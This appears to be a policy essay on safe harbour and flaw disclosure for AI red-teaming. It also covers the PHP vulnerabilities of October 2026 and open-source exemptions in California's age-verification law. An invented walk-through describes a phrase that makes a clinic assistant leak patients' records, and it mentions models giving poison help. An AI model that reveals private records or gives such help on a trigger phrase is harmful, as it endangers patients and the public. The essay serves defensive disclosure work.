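Someone who tests a closed model for dangerous behaviour often has to ask for things that the company's terms forbid. The company could close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to take legal action against people, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith, in the public interest and in line with established practice for disclosing security flaws. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide at their "sole discretion" whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important to remove that condition, since a company embarrassed by a finding could otherwise withdraw its protection.

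Researchers who download open weights have no account that a provider can suspend, although licence terms may still restrict them. This practical advantage of open release rarely comes up in arguments about marginal risk. Hugging Face had a similar problem with closed models after the July break-in, when the providers' safeguards blocked its investigation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, added three proposals for handling what testers find. Testers would report flaws on a standard form, companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared disclosure centre would pass each report to every developer it concerns. At present, someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to find five contacts and accept five sets of rules.

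AI companies have partly adopted legal protections for outside researchers. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, and Cohere permits adversarial testing by people who disclose their findings responsibly. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The EU's code of practice goes further by forbidding signatories from legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But this protection seems to cover only evaluators who have been given access by a company, so it may not help volunteers the company turned away.

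The US government has done less. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing technical locks, partly because it thought this law was not the researchers' main obstacle. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and lets members of the public report them too. But the definition covers events such as deaths or a model escaping control, so a tester who finds a flaw before anyone is hurt will usually have nothing to report. No government appears to have created the shared centre for AI flaws.

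### The PHP flaws of October 2026

For decades, software developers have used coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish the details after a set time. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the open-source language used by about 70 per cent of websites, severely strained this practice.

One of PHP's developers noticed the first signs of the worse flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several fixes. Each risked breaking existing software, giving attackers new ways to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, had few people who understood that part of the code, and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. Work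 stalled repeatedly for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

AI-assisted audits then showed how serious the flaw was. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August it reported a way to run code on other people's servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. On 24 August the firm Wiz reported another way to attack PHP. If several teams could find the flaw within weeks, attackers could too, so each week of secrecy carried a risk. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fix.

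The PHP team planned to publish its fix on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and people immediately started hunting for the flaws. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that Calif then accidentally posted a video of the attack. The PHP team brought its release forward to 21 October. The software distributor Chainguard published copies containing the fix more than six hours before the new release time, and anyone could study them to work out the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive did not dispute the timing.

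More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, as did federal websites in several other European countries. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete.

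Specialists disagree about how well the process worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, argues that the secret was largely kept and that early distribution to the biggest web hosts probably prevented many break-ins, but that luck also helped because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because either a slight danger or effective shutdowns could explain it.

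The vulnerability stayed secret for 70 days after the August reports, which gave the largest hosts time to prepare. But a small hosting company outside the group told in advance learned of the fix at the same time as attackers. Advance notice can therefore favour large firms, just as early access to a frontier model can. Officials could reduce this advantage by including an association of small hosts, although each addition to the group makes a leak more likely.

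The PHP team also depended on large AI companies for its tools. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, says that OpenAI gave the team a restricted model for checking reports, and that access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos came mostly through personal connections at a group that funds open-source security. PHP had a foundation to make those connections, which thousands of smaller projects lack. But the foundation employed only one person full time, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

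### Rules that assumed a central provider

Developers can also report flaws in laws. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how they did this with California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). The act requires operating-system providers to ask users for their age or birth date when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. That is feasible for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, and some have no central user accounts. The act also appeared to make people responsible for compliance if they had only contributed code to someone else's system or application.

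The problem was one of the act's definitions. Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* quotes the act as covering anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose device. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the bill passed with overwhelming support from both parties, and that the technology press only later began asking what "operating system" meant. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it was due to take effect in January 2027.

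Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to California's age-verification act. In February 2026 the act's author, Buffy Wicks, introduced an amending bill, AB 1856, according to CyberInsider. The final version exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Legislators also clarified that the duties apply to finished consumer products, not their components. Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that the Senate passed the bill 40–0 on 26 August and the Assembly approved the final text 69–0 the next day. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

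These changes were a success for the developers, but the exemption may be too broad. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the wording exempts any entity that distributes a qualifying system or application, so Microsoft and Google could try to claim it. EFF considers it unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product. It also continued to oppose AB 1856 because the bill also extended age checks to browsers and websites.

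Slater concludes that duties should depend on what someone knows and controls, and that open projects should not be exempt just for being open. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act works roughly this way. It largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and has lighter rules for some organisations that support such software. For open-weight models, the same principle might divide duties as follows.

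| Actor | Usually knows | Can control | Duties that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and its own test results | Whether and when to release the weights | Testing before release, published warnings and corrections |
| Hosting site | Which accounts downloaded the model | Copies on its own site | Passing on warnings, removing files |
| Person who fine-tunes the model | What they changed | Their own version | Describing the changes, and testing them if they are risky |
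| Company using the model in a product | Its customers and their complaints | Its own service | Monitoring, incident reports, installing fixes |

The principle needs a limit, because a developer could escape duties by choosing not to test or by giving up control early. It would be fairer to hold developers responsible for what they would have learned from reasonable testing, and to make their main duties apply before release, while they still control every copy.

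California's legislators heard about the Linux problem only after they had passed the act, and open-source developers needed help from organisations with lawyers to get it changed. Slater calls this a capacity gap. Few projects have anyone who understands both the code and the legislative process, and many legislatures are considering bills on AI and child safety. A regulator that relies on volunteers to spot every badly drafted definition will miss many of them. It could instead pay a few experienced maintainers to review draft rules before a vote, and ask them who in their projects would do what the rules require.

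### One flaw report from start to finish

In an invented example, a volunteer maintains a Vietnamese-language assistant for clinics, built on an open-weight model. She finds that a polite phrase makes the model reveal other patients' records, and she reports it to a regulator.

1. Receipt, day 0. The form asks for the exact version of the model, its settings, a short script that triggers the flaw, and what an attacker could gain. PHP's team asks reporters for similar details and finds that they most often neglect the last. The regulator sends the volunteer a case number and the name of someone to contact.
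2. Checking, days 1 to 5. Because the model's answers vary, an official runs the script 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without it. The model reveals records 62 times with the phrase and 3 times without. The official tries the phrase on four other models and finds that a closed one is also vulnerable.
3. Private notice, day 6. The regulator tells both developers and the main hosting site, and proposes to publish in 45 days.
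4. Fix, days 7 to 50. The closed developer changes the system on its own servers, which protects all its customers at once. The open developer trains a corrected version of the model.
5. Publication, day 51. The open developer releases the new weights. The regulator names the affected versions, explains what to do and credits the volunteer, but withholds the exact phrase for another month.

The regulator has to decide how many people to tell on day 6. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent with ten recipients and 64 per cent with 50. Telling clinics directly would protect more patients if nobody leaked the secret. A reasonable compromise is to tell clinics early only that an important update is coming, although in the PHP case even bare catalogue numbers set off a search.

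The open model becomes harder to deal with on day 51. The hosting site can write to accounts that downloaded the old weights and put a warning on the model's page, but it can't reach people who got a copy from someone else. A clinic may not know which model its software contains. A serious flaw in WordPress, the website software, was easier to deal with in July 2026 because the WordPress security team could force automatic updates, as Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) explains. Open-weight models generally have no such mechanism, and many users would refuse one.

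The clinics want the repair, but if the volunteer had instead found a way to make the model give detailed help with a poison, publishing the method would mostly assist people who wanted that help. The regulator could still ask hosting sites to remove the file and warn chemical suppliers and others who could block the harm by other means. It could also check the developer's next model for the same flaw before the weights are released. For this kind of flaw, an intake office protects the public mainly by helping to keep the flaw out of later releases.

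### Poor reports, unpaid work and unrepresentative groups

People who volunteer to attack models are more likely than other users to have technical skills, spare time and good English, and contests draw them to whatever earns points. Thirty reports about one model and three about another might only mean that ten times as many people tested the first. Once officials have a working script for a reported failure, they can largely solve this problem by running the script the same number of times on every major model and comparing the results. They can't do this for failures that nobody reports, so they may need to pay testers who speak neglected languages, as the organisers of an event like Singapore's can.

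Poor security reports are a growing problem because AI has made them so easy to write. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. If each of the 121 took four hours to check, that would be 484 hours, or about 12 weeks' full-time work for one person in a 15-week period. If the number of poor reports tripled and the number of good ones stayed the same, the team would need more than two people working full time to check them, and fewer than one report in 20 would be worth publishing.

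PHP's team accepts reports written with AI as long as the sender has reproduced the problem. It uses AI to group similar reports, but a person tries to reproduce each one and makes every decision. A regulator could adopt the same rules. It could also charge a refundable deposit, but this would deter a student in Hanoi more than a security company. It might be better to prioritise people whose earlier reports were sound, while reserving some staff time for newcomers.

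Much of this work is unpaid or depends on temporary funding. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, explains that the PHP Foundation used a grant to hire short-term help with the influx of reports. If an AI regulator sends a volunteer project a flaw notice with a 45-day deadline, someone may have to give up evenings and weekends to meet it. A government that wants quick repairs could fund them, which would cost far less than taking dozens of public services offline.

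Well-funded groups may also present themselves as the community. Microsoft's open letter on open weights lists the Linux Foundation and Mozilla alongside chip makers and investors. Another signatory, the American Innovators Network, speaks for start-ups and has had backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Both firms also signed, so one set of interests appears three times. Such groups can still be right, and small developers may agree with them. But officials who hear only from organisations that can send someone to a meeting will hear mostly from those with rich sponsors. Officials running consultations should ask each group who funds it and how many of its members build or maintain models themselves.

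An office that collects flaw reports would risk having them stolen, as the federal clearinghouse for software flaws does. Its files would include working attacks on models that people can't update, and some might describe how to get a model's help with weapons. The regulator could store the attack method separately from the rest of each report and show it only to people who need to reproduce the flaw. For the most dangerous subjects, it should ask volunteers to stop testing at the first sign that a model will help and leave the rest to specialists in a secure laboratory.
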